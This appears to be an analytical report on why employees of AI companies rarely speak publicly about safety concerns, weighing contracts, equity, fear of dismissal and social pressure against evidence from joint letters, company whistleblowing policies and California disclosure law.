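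Joshua Achiam's experience at OpenAI in October 2025 was closer to that harder case. OpenAI had subpoenaed small nonprofits that had criticised it. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of one of them, Encode, accused the company of using its legal battle with Elon Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics, and of trying to undermine a California AI safety bill while legislators were still debating it. The Decoder reports that Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly questioned the company's tactics. He introduced his criticism as "possibly a risk to my whole career", and Fortune (2025) notes that he wrote in a personal capacity.

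Achiam's fear is compatible with his 2024 claim that staff could discuss AI's risks in public, since an employee can feel free to discuss AI in general and still be afraid to criticise how their employer treats its opponents. His remark shows that even a senior employee thought such criticism might end his career. It doesn't show whether he was more afraid of dismissal or of losing his standing with colleagues and future employers.

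Colleagues who did not join him may not have known about the subpoenas. Zvi's *OpenAI #15* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who suspected that almost nobody at the company knew about them.

### Silence in other workplaces

People keep quiet at work even when they have no valuable equity to lose. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) interviewed 40 employees from several industries about whether they could raise problems with their bosses. About 85% said that at least once they had felt unable to raise a concern they thought was important. The most common reason was fear that others would see them negatively, for instance as troublemakers, and that this would damage relationships they valued. Fewer mentioned fear of punishment.

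The study was small, and it was about speaking to a boss rather than to the public. It also relied on interviewees' explanations of their own behaviour, which aren't always accurate. Still, it makes the social explanation more credible for AI companies, where teams are close and staff depend on one another for information.

Research on people who did speak suggests that many felt social pressure too. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) took a random sample from public lists of notable whistleblowers, with cases from 1978 to 2020. They found that social pressure, fear of retaliation, and doubt that anyone would act on a report were each present in 40% to 80% of cases. At least 87% of the whistleblowers appeared to have a moral motive, which may explain how they overcame these obstacles.

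All 30 people eventually spoke, and their warnings succeeded. The study therefore can't show how many others stayed silent because of social pressure, or whether social pressure silences more people than fear of retaliation does. Beri and Baker also collected information about colleagues who kept quiet, but considered it too sparse and imprecise to publish.

### Separating social pressure from fear of dismissal

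A sceptic could object that social pressure can explain either choice, since we can say that employees who stay silent gave in to it and that those who speak overcame it. Social pressure is also hard to separate from fear of dismissal, because an employee who loses a manager's trust may later lose their job. To test the explanation, we need situations in which the two would lead people to behave differently.

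| Situation | If fear of dismissal keeps people quiet | If social pressure keeps people quiet |
|---|---|---|
| An employee leaves, with no promise of silence and no equity at risk | They criticise the company soon afterwards | They still avoid criticising former teammates |
| A law reliably prevents dismissal for speaking | Many more people speak | Little changes |
| An anonymous poll shows that most of a team is worried | Little changes | Many more people speak |
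| An outside evaluator interviews a team together and tells managers nothing | People speak frankly | People watch what they say in front of one another |

None of these tests is perfect. Someone who has left may still worry about finding another job in the industry. A poll could also reduce fear of dismissal, because a company would find it hard to dismiss most of a team. An experiment could better separate social pressure from fear of retaliation. It would tell one randomly chosen group of employees only what their colleagues think and another only how the law protects them, then compare how willing each group is to speak. No AI company appears to have published such an experiment.

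Between March 2025 and February 2026, AIWI counted 16 cases in which insiders raised concerns anonymously through journalists, compared with six cases involving named whistleblowers over a much longer period. The growth of anonymous disclosure doesn't settle the question, because we would expect it under either explanation. Anonymity protects an employee from disapproving colleagues as well as from a vengeful manager.

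Conversations with outside evaluators could be more revealing. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) write in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that employees may censor themselves during such reviews, but may also reveal problems they had not shared with senior management. An evaluator who interviewed people alone and with their teammates could compare what they said in each setting.

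The cases of Barnes and Labenz are the closest available evidence of how people act when an employer has little power over them. After leaving OpenAI, Barnes worried less about money than about keeping AI companies' trust. Labenz did not depend on OpenAI for income and held no equity in it, yet he hesitated to go to the press. He was unsure how serious the problem was and which journalist to trust, and he worried that publicity would attract more investment and speed up AI development. His doubts had little to do with dismissal, and most did not come from social pressure either.

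## The view that most employees have not been silenced

One view is that most employees of AI companies have nothing alarming to tell the public, and that those with a concern raise it at work. Explanations based on contracts, money, dismissal and social pressure assume instead that many employees have something alarming to tell and that something stops them. OpenAI's research leaders expressed the first view in a note of 9 October 2026, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reprints. "Safety and research debates happen every day at OpenAI, often spirited and highly critical," they wrote. They were defending the dismissal of the three researchers, which OpenAI blames on mishandled information, so they had a reason to describe the company as open. If they are right, employees who seem silent to the public are arguing about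 safety inside the company.

### Employees who are not worried

Most people at a large AI company never see a dangerous test result. They sell subscriptions, recruit staff or keep the servers running. Safety researchers do see such results, and some judge the risk acceptable or think their company handles it better than its rivals would. An Anthropic employee answering questions online about the company's anonymous reporting line wrote that they would just post a concern in a suitable Slack channel.

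Employees can also disagree with a decision without being alarmed by it. In its policy on raising concerns, OpenAI (2026) asks staff who dislike a decision to consider whether it was made in good faith, with sound reasoning and after real debate. If so, it says, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". An employee who accepts this may lose an argument about a launch and think the decision was mistaken, but see no reason to tell a reporter.

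Outsiders, though, can't tell whether an employee is silent from fear or from lack of concern. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no public record of whistleblowing, retaliation or leaks at the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai or the European company Mistral. All three got an F for governance. Their employees may be content, or they may have no safe way to complain.

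An anonymous survey with the right questions could help. The Institute's standard for good practice includes a survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 300 are worried about safety. The 700 who aren't worried have never had to find out how the company responds to concerns, and they all agree with the statement. The 300 who are worried all disagree. The company meets the 70% threshold, although every employee with a concern is afraid to raise it.

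The survey should therefore also ask whether people are worried, and report the worried employees' answers separately. Comparing anonymous answers with signed ones would also help. If 10% of a team call a launch unsafe in signed answers and 40% do so anonymously, many are hiding their worry. If both figures are 10%, the team is probably no more worried than it appears.

Petitions are a poorer test. The 394 OpenAI employees who signed Pacing the Frontier were willing to call publicly for slower development. Those who didn't sign may have been unworried, but they may also have disliked the proposed remedy or feared the consequences of signing.

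### Arguing from inside

A worried employee may still decide that staying and arguing would do more good than a public statement. A researcher who thinks their company tests its models too hastily, for example, can stay, see the next model before the public does, ask for another test, and try to persuade whoever decides on the launch. If they resign and publish their concerns, they may get a week of press coverage, and the company may replace them with someone less worried.

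Staff objections influence AI companies partly because researchers are hard to replace. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, the podcast host Wiblin argues that companies are scared their employees will decide the companies are "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire talented people. He adds that many people inside the companies want to do the right thing, so someone with a good argument can find allies. He still wants some employees to quit and speak publicly.

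The choice depends on how often the researcher expects to win. Suppose they foresee five safety disputes over the next two years and think they have a 20% chance of winning each one from inside. They can expect to win:

5 × 0.20 = 1 dispute

Suppose a researcher expects five disputes with managers. They think going public now has a 50% chance of settling one dispute their way, but they would then have no say in the others. On average, that wins half a dispute. Staying wins more if their chance in each dispute is above 10%, and they believe it is, so they stay. If the chance is really 5%, staying wins only a quarter of a dispute on average, and they should go public. The numbers are invented, but the choice depends heavily on an estimate that is easy to get wrong, because managers who listen politely and change nothing can keep a researcher hopeful for years.

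Staying at the company and keeping quiet also has drawbacks. The public doesn't hear the researcher's warning, and the company can point to the researcher's presence as a sign that it takes safety seriously. The researcher's work may help build the system they are worried about, and if they speak later, people will ask why they waited.

David Robinson, who led work on safety transparency at OpenAI, resigned in 2026 after more than three years there. He wrote in an essay for The Atlantic that the company fixes problems only once they emerge. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he thought he should have stayed and fought for a fundamental change in the company's thinking, but the speed of events inside OpenAI made this next to impossible. He left because he no longer thought he could win, but a colleague with more influence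 over a narrower question might have decided, just as sincerely, to stay.

Outsiders can't easily tell an employee who chooses to raise concerns internally from one whose silence the company has bought. Two researchers might each have $3 million in unvested equity, turn down interviews, and tell friends that they can do more good inside. One might still object to something every week, while the other stopped a year ago. Their internal messages would show the difference, but those are confidential. The second researcher may sincerely believe in the case for staying, because people with $3 million at stake have a strong reason to find it convincing.

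Some behaviour would help to show whether researchers stay at a company for their equity or for the influence they have there. A researcher who stays after selling most of their equity probably has another reason to be there. Deciding in advance what would make them leave is also informative. If someone tells a friend in January that they will resign if the company skips a particular test, and is still there in June after the company has skipped it, influence is a less convincing explanation.

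### Reasons for confidentiality

Some information about AI systems would be dangerous in the wrong hands. OpenAI says it forbids staff to reveal trade secrets because its technology has implications for US national security. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software and wrote working attacks for them without human guidance. An employee who published those results to prove that the model was dangerous could have given criminals working attacks before anyone had repaired the software. Records of how people use a model can also contain private conversations that those people never agreed to make public.

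Outsiders can misread a disclosure even when it is true. Suppose an early version of a model helps with 30 out of 1,000 dangerous requests. The company then improves its safeguards, and the version it releases helps with only one of them. An employee who saw only the first test could truthfully tell a reporter that the model failed 3% of the time, and readers would think this described the released version. The company could correct the story only by publishing more test results, and attackers might learn from those which requests still work.

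Companies also need some secrecy to function. Transformer says executives are right to fear that staff could leak trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing, or make a company unmanageable.

These are good reasons to keep some facts secret, but as Saunders pointed out, confidentiality agreements can also cover facts that are merely awkward for the company. To check how much silence these reasons justify, an independent reviewer could sample the concerns that staff had wanted to disclose and count how many would have exposed a trade secret, a security weakness or someone's personal data. The companies' rules are about right if most would have, but mainly protect the companies from embarrassment if few would have.

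AIWI runs Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders ask independent experts questions anonymously and without revealing confidential information. The answers could keep a researcher from mistaking a harmless result for a dangerous one. But an expert who hears only a general description may not learn the detail that makes a result alarming.

### The companies' whistleblowing policies

This view depends on employees having somewhere to raise concerns. In October 2024, after the scandal over its exit agreements, OpenAI became the first leading AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy. The first version was three pages long, and the January 2026 revision is thirteen.

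OpenAI employees can report misconduct to a manager, human resources, the legal team or the security team, among others, as well as to Compliance and its anonymous Integrity Line. The company promises not to retaliate against anyone who reports in good faith, and its definition of retaliation includes subtle acts such as deliberately isolating a person. It also says it cannot use the Integrity Line's technical data to identify an anonymous reporter. Staff may contact the reporter 30 to 45 days after some investigations, including those into retaliation, to ask whether anyone has punished them.

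Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025, covering breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company describes internal reports of such breaches as legally protected from retaliation, but AIWI was still trying to find out which law the company was relying on. Before then, Anthropic had publicly identified three main channels for employees' safety concerns, with confidentiality protections, according to Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025).

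Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their policies by January 2026, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). In a survey reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI answered that it had a policy but kept it private, and Z.ai preferred not to answer. The Institute's most recent grades for governance and accountability, from July 2026, do not simply follow publication:

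| Company | Policy published by January 2026 | Governance grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Only on breaches of its safety commitments | B |
| OpenAI | Yes | C |
| Google DeepMind | No | C- |
| Meta | No | D+ |
| xAI | No | F |

A panel of seven experts awarded the grades, which also reflect each company's legal structure and its past treatment of critics. Better policies alone can't explain Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, because the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) had given Anthropic 4.7 out of 10 and OpenAI 4.8. Google scored highest, at 4.9, while Meta scored 2.2 and xAI 1.0.

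The grades have weaknesses. They rely partly on what companies report about themselves, and the Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack and the dismissals at OpenAI. One of the seven panellists also leads Encode, the nonprofit whose general counsel had accused OpenAI of intimidating critics.

At Meta, a written policy may matter little. The Institute considered the company's policy reasonable by 2026 but thought Meta undermined it by suppressing dissent. After Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, published a memoir criticising the company, Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars her from promoting the book or disparaging Meta, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. The company says she broke a non-disparagement agreement she signed on leaving. Her case was not about AI safety, but an AI researcher at Meta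 could reasonably give it more weight than the policy.

### Reports that reach the company's lawyers

Critics of OpenAI's first policy objected that reports went through its legal team, which would also defend the company if the reporter sued. Those lawyers owe loyalty to the company, so if an employee reports that managers hid a failed test, they may want to fix the problem but may also want to limit what the company admits in writing. The National Whistleblower Center, a US advocacy group, advises insiders in general to avoid internal channels for this reason, especially when a legal department handles the reports.

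A company can answer that its lawyers know which practices are illegal and can warn executives of the penalties, which may get a problem fixed faster than a researcher's complaint would. When AIWI took its criticisms to OpenAI's leaders, they said they were already revising the policy. The revised policy gives Compliance the central role, and AIWI judged that it wholly or partly met eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including three of the five AIWI considered critical. When claims surfaced in September 2026 that OpenAI's legal team had discouraged investigation of an AI incident, the company called them false, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*.

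The revision doesn't settle the matter. AIWI could not tell how independent Compliance is of the legal team and executives, and found no way for an employee to appeal an outcome. OpenAI's security staff, who look for leakers, may also lead investigations into reported misconduct. The company promises to check for conflicts of interest before assigning a case, but an employee who has discussed a concern with an outside evaluator might still hesitate to explain it to the security staff.

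AIWI also cites research by Kohn and colleagues, who found that people who had reported internally brought over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This does not prove that internal channels are dangerous. If 90% of all whistleblowers report internally first, they would account for about 90% of the cases even if reporting to a regulator were just as risky.

### The campaign to publish policies and results

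In July 2025 AIWI began a campaign for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. More than 30 organisations and experts backed it, including Transparency International and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, according to AIWI's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025). The campaigners argue that a policy describes procedures and contains no trade secrets, so the usual case for confidentiality does not apply. Anthropic published its policy less than five months later. Alphabet and Meta did not answer when Transformer asked whether they would do the same. One AI company, which AIWI has not named, sent the campaigners a cease-and-desist letter.

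The campaign's second demand is that companies publish how many reports they received, what they did about them, and how many of the people who made them later left. When AIWI rated OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral, none published such figures, and OpenAI did not commit to doing so in its 2026 revision. In a 2024 study of about 70 Dutch companies, 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

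These figures would be the best test of whether internal channels work. If 40 employees reported safety concerns in a year, the company changed something in 15 cases, and the 40 were no more likely than their colleagues to leave, the claim that employees don't need to go public would look strong. It would look weak if the company had changed nothing and half of the 40 had left. A low number of reports would be harder to interpret, since it could mean there were few problems or nobody trusted the system. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies, in which companies with more reports tended to face fewer and smaller government fines and fewer major lawsuits. This supports the idea that internal reporting can be useful, though well-run companies may both receive more reports and break fewer laws.

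### How few people need to be silent

Sayidali and colleagues write that employees who see AI's risks first "are telling us that they cannot speak freely". They base this on people who eventually spoke or lost their jobs, and we can't learn much from those people about the thousands of colleagues who never complained. The view that most employees have not been silenced better explains why those colleagues didn't complain. It also explains why safety researchers who think AI could kill everyone keep working at companies that build it, since many believe they can make it safer from inside.

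The view that most employees have not been silenced is less able to explain why some speak out anonymously. The four signatories of the Right to Warn letter who still worked at OpenAI all withheld their names, as did the insiders who spoke to Axios in November 2026. They had evidently decided that arguing internally was not enough, and they would have had less reason to stay anonymous if they had felt safe.

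Employees who have been silenced are a small minority, but they may be the only ones who would otherwise report a safety problem. Suppose 20 people at a company with 5,000 employees know that a model failed an important test before its release. Five think the failure was harmless, and five are satisfied with objecting internally. The other ten want to tell a regulator but are afraid to. The regulator doesn't find out, even though only 0.2% of the staff have been silenced.

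## What employees did when a barrier fell

If a barrier keeps employees quiet, some of them will probably speak once it is removed. In May 2024 OpenAI released most of its former staff from their promise never to criticise it. Joint letters have lowered a different barrier, the risk of being dismissed or sued, because a company can hardly do either to several hundred people for signing the same letter.

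### OpenAI's former staff after the release

The competing explanations predicted different behaviour from the people OpenAI released.

| Main reason for silence | What released staff should have done |
|---|---|
| Contracts | Criticised the company soon afterwards, mostly in opinions, because confidentiality still applied |
| Money | Waited until they had sold their equity or trusted OpenAI not to take it |
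| Fear of career damage | Spoken if they had left the industry, and kept quiet if they still needed work in it |
| Loyalty and social pressure | Kept quiet until former colleagues spoke, then joined them |
| Nothing alarming to say | Carried on as before |

Very few people announced that they were free of non-disparagement obligations. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* had found five by about June 2024, or 1% of the 500 or so who might have signed. The post invited others to come forward, because each announcement would make the silence of anyone still bound more noticeable. But the number of announcements is a poor measure of how many people were free, since Piper's sources suggested that OpenAI had released nearly everyone. She was not surprised that most of them made no public statement.

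Some readers of the post expected more from former employees who now worked in AI policy or evaluated models. A secret promise not to criticise OpenAI would have been a serious conflict of interest in those jobs, so they had a reason to say they were free of it. Hilton answered that not wanting to seem partisan usually gives people in such roles an extra reason not to criticise any one company. Barnes also listed the wish to be a neutral expert as one of the biggest deterrents to criticism. An employee who keeps quiet for that reason may still be worried, even though nobody has silenced them.

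Public criticism is a better measure than announcements. Twelve days after the release, five former OpenAI employees signed the Right to Warn letter by name, and two more signed it anonymously. In April 2025, twelve former employees submitted a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which was trying to end its nonprofit parent's control. According to Fortune, they accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit roots and betraying the mission that had drawn them to it. Several of them also signed an open letter on the subject that month, as did four former OpenAI researchers who had not joined the brief.

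Together, the brief and the open letter carried the names of at least 16 former employees, about 3% of 500. Some of them had not needed the release to speak freely. Kokotajlo had refused to sign the exit papers, Gretchen Krueger had never been bound by the terms, and Steven Adler left after OpenAI had dropped them. But the count leaves out people who criticised the company on their own, in posts or interviews, and nobody appears to have published a full list.

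Whether 16 is a small number depends on how many of the 500 had something critical to say. If 400 did, only 4% of them spoke, and the release made little difference. If only 20 did, 80% of them spoke, and the release may have worked almost perfectly. Outsiders can't count the people who wanted to speak, so the total could mean that other barriers remained or that most former staff had no complaint.

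A better test would compare people who signed the terms with people who never did. If the terms were the main barrier, those who never signed should have criticised OpenAI more often before May 2024, and the difference should have shrunk afterwards. If both groups were equally quiet throughout, the terms mattered little. The comparison would still be imperfect, because people who refused to sign were probably more inclined to criticise OpenAI anyway.

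The brief came almost eleven months after the release, so the release can explain why some signatories were able to speak but not why they waited until April 2025. By then they had a specific decision to oppose, a lawyer to file for them and former colleagues to sign beside them. This timing supports the social explanation more than the contractual one. It also suggests that removing a barrier can have no visible effect until people have an occasion to speak.

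### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

A contract clause barred some Google DeepMind staff in Britain from ever criticising the company. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had resigned over Google's work with the US and Israeli militaries, told the BBC about the clause on 21 October 2026. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had resigned over Google's military work earlier that month, posted its wording the same day. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that a Google executive told staff on 30 October that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. Google has also dropped the lifetime restriction for new hires but has not changed existing contracts.

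The clause did not silence Liguori and Kirsch, who criticised Google while it still applied to them. It cannot have had much effect on current staff who learned of it only when Liguori's interview prompted them to check their contracts. It could still have deterred people who knew about it. One employee doubted that it was enforceable and thought that, if it was not, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people".

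If many former staff now criticise Google, that will strengthen the case that contracts had kept them quiet. But a few weeks is too short to tell, and a cautious person may want more than an executive's internal assurance before speaking publicly.

### Joint letters

Employees of AI companies have often criticised a policy together when few would have done so alone. The signature counts below come from different points in each letter's circulation.

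| Date and letter | Demand | Signers | Status | Anonymous | Company reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024, Right to Warn | Freedom to raise risk-related concerns | 13 | 5 current, 8 former | 46% | OpenAI defended its safety record and welcomed debate |
| September 2024, on California's SB 1047 | That the governor sign an AI safety bill | More than 100 | Current and former | Unclear | OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the bill, while Anthropic gave it qualified support |
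| February 2026, We Will Not Be Divided | That Google and OpenAI refuse certain military uses | Over 450, later nearly 1,000 | Current | About 50% at the count of 450 | Altman told staff that OpenAI would keep the same limits |
| April 2026, Google staff petition | No classified military work | About 600 | Current | Unclear | Google went ahead with a deal |
| July 2026, Pacing the Frontier | US support for tools to slow AI development if necessary | 1,134 on the first day | Current | 24% | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it |

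A small group, mostly former staff, signed the Right to Warn letter, and well-known scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio endorsed it. OpenAI replied that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial", according to Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter*. Many more people signed the SB 1047 letter a few months later. Its signers from OpenAI, Google and Meta publicly supported a bill that their employers had opposed and that the governor later vetoed.

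The Pentagon wanted to use AI models for domestic mass surveillance and for weapons that kill without human oversight, and Anthropic had refused. We Will Not Be Divided, organised by people outside the companies, asked staff at Google and OpenAI to urge their own leaders to refuse too. It said the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand". This is close to a description of pluralistic ignorance, though between companies rather than within one.

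Support for the letter grew quickly once it was public. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* reported just over 200 signers on the first Thursday evening, more than 160 of them from Google. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported over 450 soon afterwards, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* later reported nearly a thousand. Some people may have signed because others had, but the dispute was also in the news every day, and many may have heard about the letter late.

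Google's staff pressed their employer in other ways. More than 100 of its AI employees wrote to the chief scientist, Jeff Dean, demanding the same limits, according to The Decoder. Dean had already voiced support for Anthropic's position, and in March he joined more than 30 Google and OpenAI employees in a court brief backing Anthropic against the government (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). In April about 600 employees asked Google's leaders to avoid classified military work altogether. Google signed a deal with the Pentagon anyway, and several researchers later resigned, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*. One of them, Alex Turner, wrote that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign.

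These efforts suggest that employees will sometimes oppose their own company in public. The subject may have made this easier, because the companies' military work was already public. Signers could object to it without using inside information or accusing a teammate of careless work.

### How anonymous signing works

An organiser who accepts anonymous signatures first has to confirm that each signer works where they claim to. The organiser might send a code to their work email address, ask for a photograph of their staff badge, or have a trusted colleague vouch for them. The public list then shows only a line such as "Anonymous, Google", and a careful organiser deletes the proof afterwards.

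Signers and readers both have to trust the organiser, who could reveal names or invent signatures. If the organiser checks employees by sending a code to their work email, the employer may be able to see that it arrived. It would be safer for one organisation to check employees and give each a one-time code, and for another to accept signatures with valid codes without learning who held them.

Even a perfect system for signing anonymously gives less protection at a small company. The Pacing the Frontier list includes an anonymous signer from Imbue, which has far fewer employees than Google. A manager trying to guess who signed would have few candidates.

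### Why the anonymous shares are not a trend

Six of the 13 Right to Warn signatories withheld their names, and about half of the people who had signed We Will Not Be Divided did so at the count of 450. A copy of the first-day list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 867 named and 267 anonymous signers:

6 ÷ 13 ≈ 46%

267 ÷ 1,134 ≈ 24%

The letters differ too much to show that employees have become braver since 2024. Right to Warn had only 13 signatories, so one person's decision would have moved the anonymous share by about eight percentage points. It also mixed current and former staff. Four of the five current employees signed anonymously (80%), compared with two of the eight former employees (25%). This gap would be expected if current employees feared dismissal, though the numbers are tiny.

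The risk of signing also varied. Right to Warn and We Will Not Be Divided made demands of employers, and the second took a side in a dispute with the US government. Pacing the Frontier was addressed to the government, and its signers had their leaders' support. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Signing by name in July 2026 may therefore have taken no more courage than signing anonymously in 2024.

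The shares also leave out anyone who was too frightened to sign at all. Suppose that of 100 employees who support a letter, 40 will sign by name, 40 will sign only anonymously, and 20 won't sign because they don't trust the organisers with their names. If the organisers accept anonymous signatures, half the signers will be anonymous. If they don't, none will be, although the employees are just as afraid.

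The letter had 267 anonymous signers, even though their bosses supported it. Some may have signed before they knew of the endorsements. Others may have worried about online abuse, future employers or their immigration status, or just disliked publicity. The list does not record their reasons, so we can't assume that they feared retaliation.

### Who signed Pacing the Frontier

Korbak and colleagues credit Jasmine Wang, one of the researchers OpenAI later dismissed, with coining the term "pacing". The word helped because it didn't commit anyone to a pause. The signatories asked for the ability to slow AI development later if necessary, not for any company to slow down now. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they didn't want a pause.

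Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* argues that the organisers went about as far as they could without losing important signatories, and that many people would not have signed a letter containing the word "stop". Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants much stronger action, complained that the letter was softpedalling. Both may be right. The number of signatures shows how many people would support a mild request, but a blunter letter with 200 names might have been better evidence of courage.

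Zvi's post also includes Andrew Trask's estimates of the share of each company's staff who had signed by the evening of 28 July. Trask took the staff totals from LinkedIn, so they are rough.

| Company | Share of staff who had signed | Signers | Estimated staff, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

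In a post that appears in Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Wang later guessed that 8–10% of employees at leading AI companies had signed. By then 1,386 had signed, which would be about 5% of staff by Trask's figures. The estimates differ mainly because it is unclear who counts as working at a leading AI company, but by either estimate at least 90% did not sign.

Anthropic's employees were the most likely to sign, though they were less than four months from a stock market listing that would make many of them rich. This counts against the idea that equity stops people from expressing any concern about AI. It is weaker evidence about whether equity discourages criticism of Anthropic itself, because the company supported the letter and employees had little reason to think that repeating their chief executive's view would hurt the share price.

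Meta is a better test of employees' independence because its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked rival companies for talk "overwhelmingly filled with doom" on the day its chief scientist signed. The first-day list has 62 signers from Meta, some anonymous. Those who gave their names took a position their chief executive was publicly ridiculing, although the chief scientist's signature gave them some cover. Zvi noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing. Its staff may have disagreed, felt less safe signing, or never received the letter.

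Some people signed to show colleagues where they stood. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. Pacing the Frontier grew by only 22% after publication, from 1,134 signatures to 1,386, which suggests that pluralistic ignorance was not what kept most of the others from signing. If many of them had kept quiet only because they felt alone, seeing 1,134 signatures should have led a large second group to sign. We Will Not Be Divided more than quadrupled after its first evening, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because Pacing the Frontier had circulated privately before publication and many willing people had already signed.

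### From a joint statement to a disclosure

Signing a general statement is much easier than criticising one's own company, and criticism is easier than revealing a fact. Only 70 of the 1,134 first-day signers (6%) added a public comment. Some comments were stronger than the letter. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote of a "deadly race", and his colleague Micah Carroll wrote that the world might soon want an indefinite ban on AI development. But both were describing the whole industry, and neither accused OpenAI of a particular failure.

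A few employees did criticise their own company individually while still working there. Tomek Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI dismissed him, Wang and Mikita Balesni soon afterwards, though it denies that their opinions were the reason. All three had signed Pacing the Frontier in July, as had almost 400 of their colleagues. Yet when Zvi wrote about the dismissals in October, he found that people at OpenAI had not commented publicly. Colleagues may have been afraid or thought that they didn't know enough to take a side.

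Fear of dismissal is a poor explanation for silence about AI's dangers in general, since hundreds of current employees signed a warning about them. It could still plausibly explain why employees don't criticise their own employer. There is less evidence that fear of a ruined career keeps them silent. Jan Leike joined Anthropic soon after criticising OpenAI, and the first-day list shows him there alongside Todor Markov and, apparently, William Saunders, who had also criticised OpenAI publicly. A researcher who criticises one AI company can evidently still work at another. But a competitor may be less willing to hire someone who has leaked a rival's secrets than someone who has criticised the rival.

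Of the possible explanations, the letters most support social pressure, since people were more willing to speak when respected colleagues did too. But people would behave the same way if they were counting on the size of the group to protect them from retaliation, so the letters cannot distinguish between the two explanations. An anonymous vote on whether a particular model was safe to release would come closer to doing so, especially if staff could then sign the result.

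Many employees evidently could express concern and most chose not to sign, which also supports the view that most were never silenced. Some of those who declined may still have been worried.

None of the letters tested the effect of confidentiality agreements. The signatories called for rules, limits or the freedom to speak, and nobody had to reveal a failed safety test to sign. An employee who knows of a failed test is still bound by the same agreement, and cannot lawfully break it just because a colleague signed a letter.

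## What disclosure rights employees have now

An employee who reveals a failed safety test usually breaks a confidentiality agreement, unless the law gives them a disclosure right. Disclosure rights protect people who report certain kinds of danger or wrongdoing to certain recipients. In the United States, these rights mostly cover reports to managers and public authorities. Employees who go to the press or the public have much less protection, and the constitutional right to free speech doesn't help them because it restricts the government, not private employers.

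No federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* points out that employees of listed companies may be able to use the Sarbanes-Oxley Act if they report securities or shareholder fraud. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 probably brought its staff under this law. If the company told investors that a model had passed a test it had failed, an employee who reported the lie could have a claim. An OpenAI employee in the same position probably could not, because OpenAI is not listed. The law would not protect either employee for reporting a danger that the company had described honestly.

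### California's general law

Many leading AI companies are headquartered in California, where Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects employees in every industry. An employer may not punish an employee for reporting a suspected breach of the law to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. It also may not adopt rules against such reports. The protection applies even if the employee is mistaken, as long as they had reasonable cause for their suspicion. Employees who win in court can recover lost pay and legal fees, and the employer may owe a penalty of up to $10,000.

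The weakness of Section 1102.5 is that the employee must suspect something illegal. Bullock and Arnold compare AI with the file-sharing service Napster, which launched in 1999, when it was unclear whether its practices were lawful. By the time courts had ruled on Napster, many new services were using slightly different technology, and the Supreme Court did not settle their legal position until 2005. AI researchers may likewise see a danger years before any legislature bans it.

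### SB 53

California partly filled this gap with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some of their employees can now report a serious danger even if the company has broken no law.

The right belongs only to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities should qualify, but an engineer who helped train a model and saw an alarming result may not. The definition does not mention contractors or former employees.

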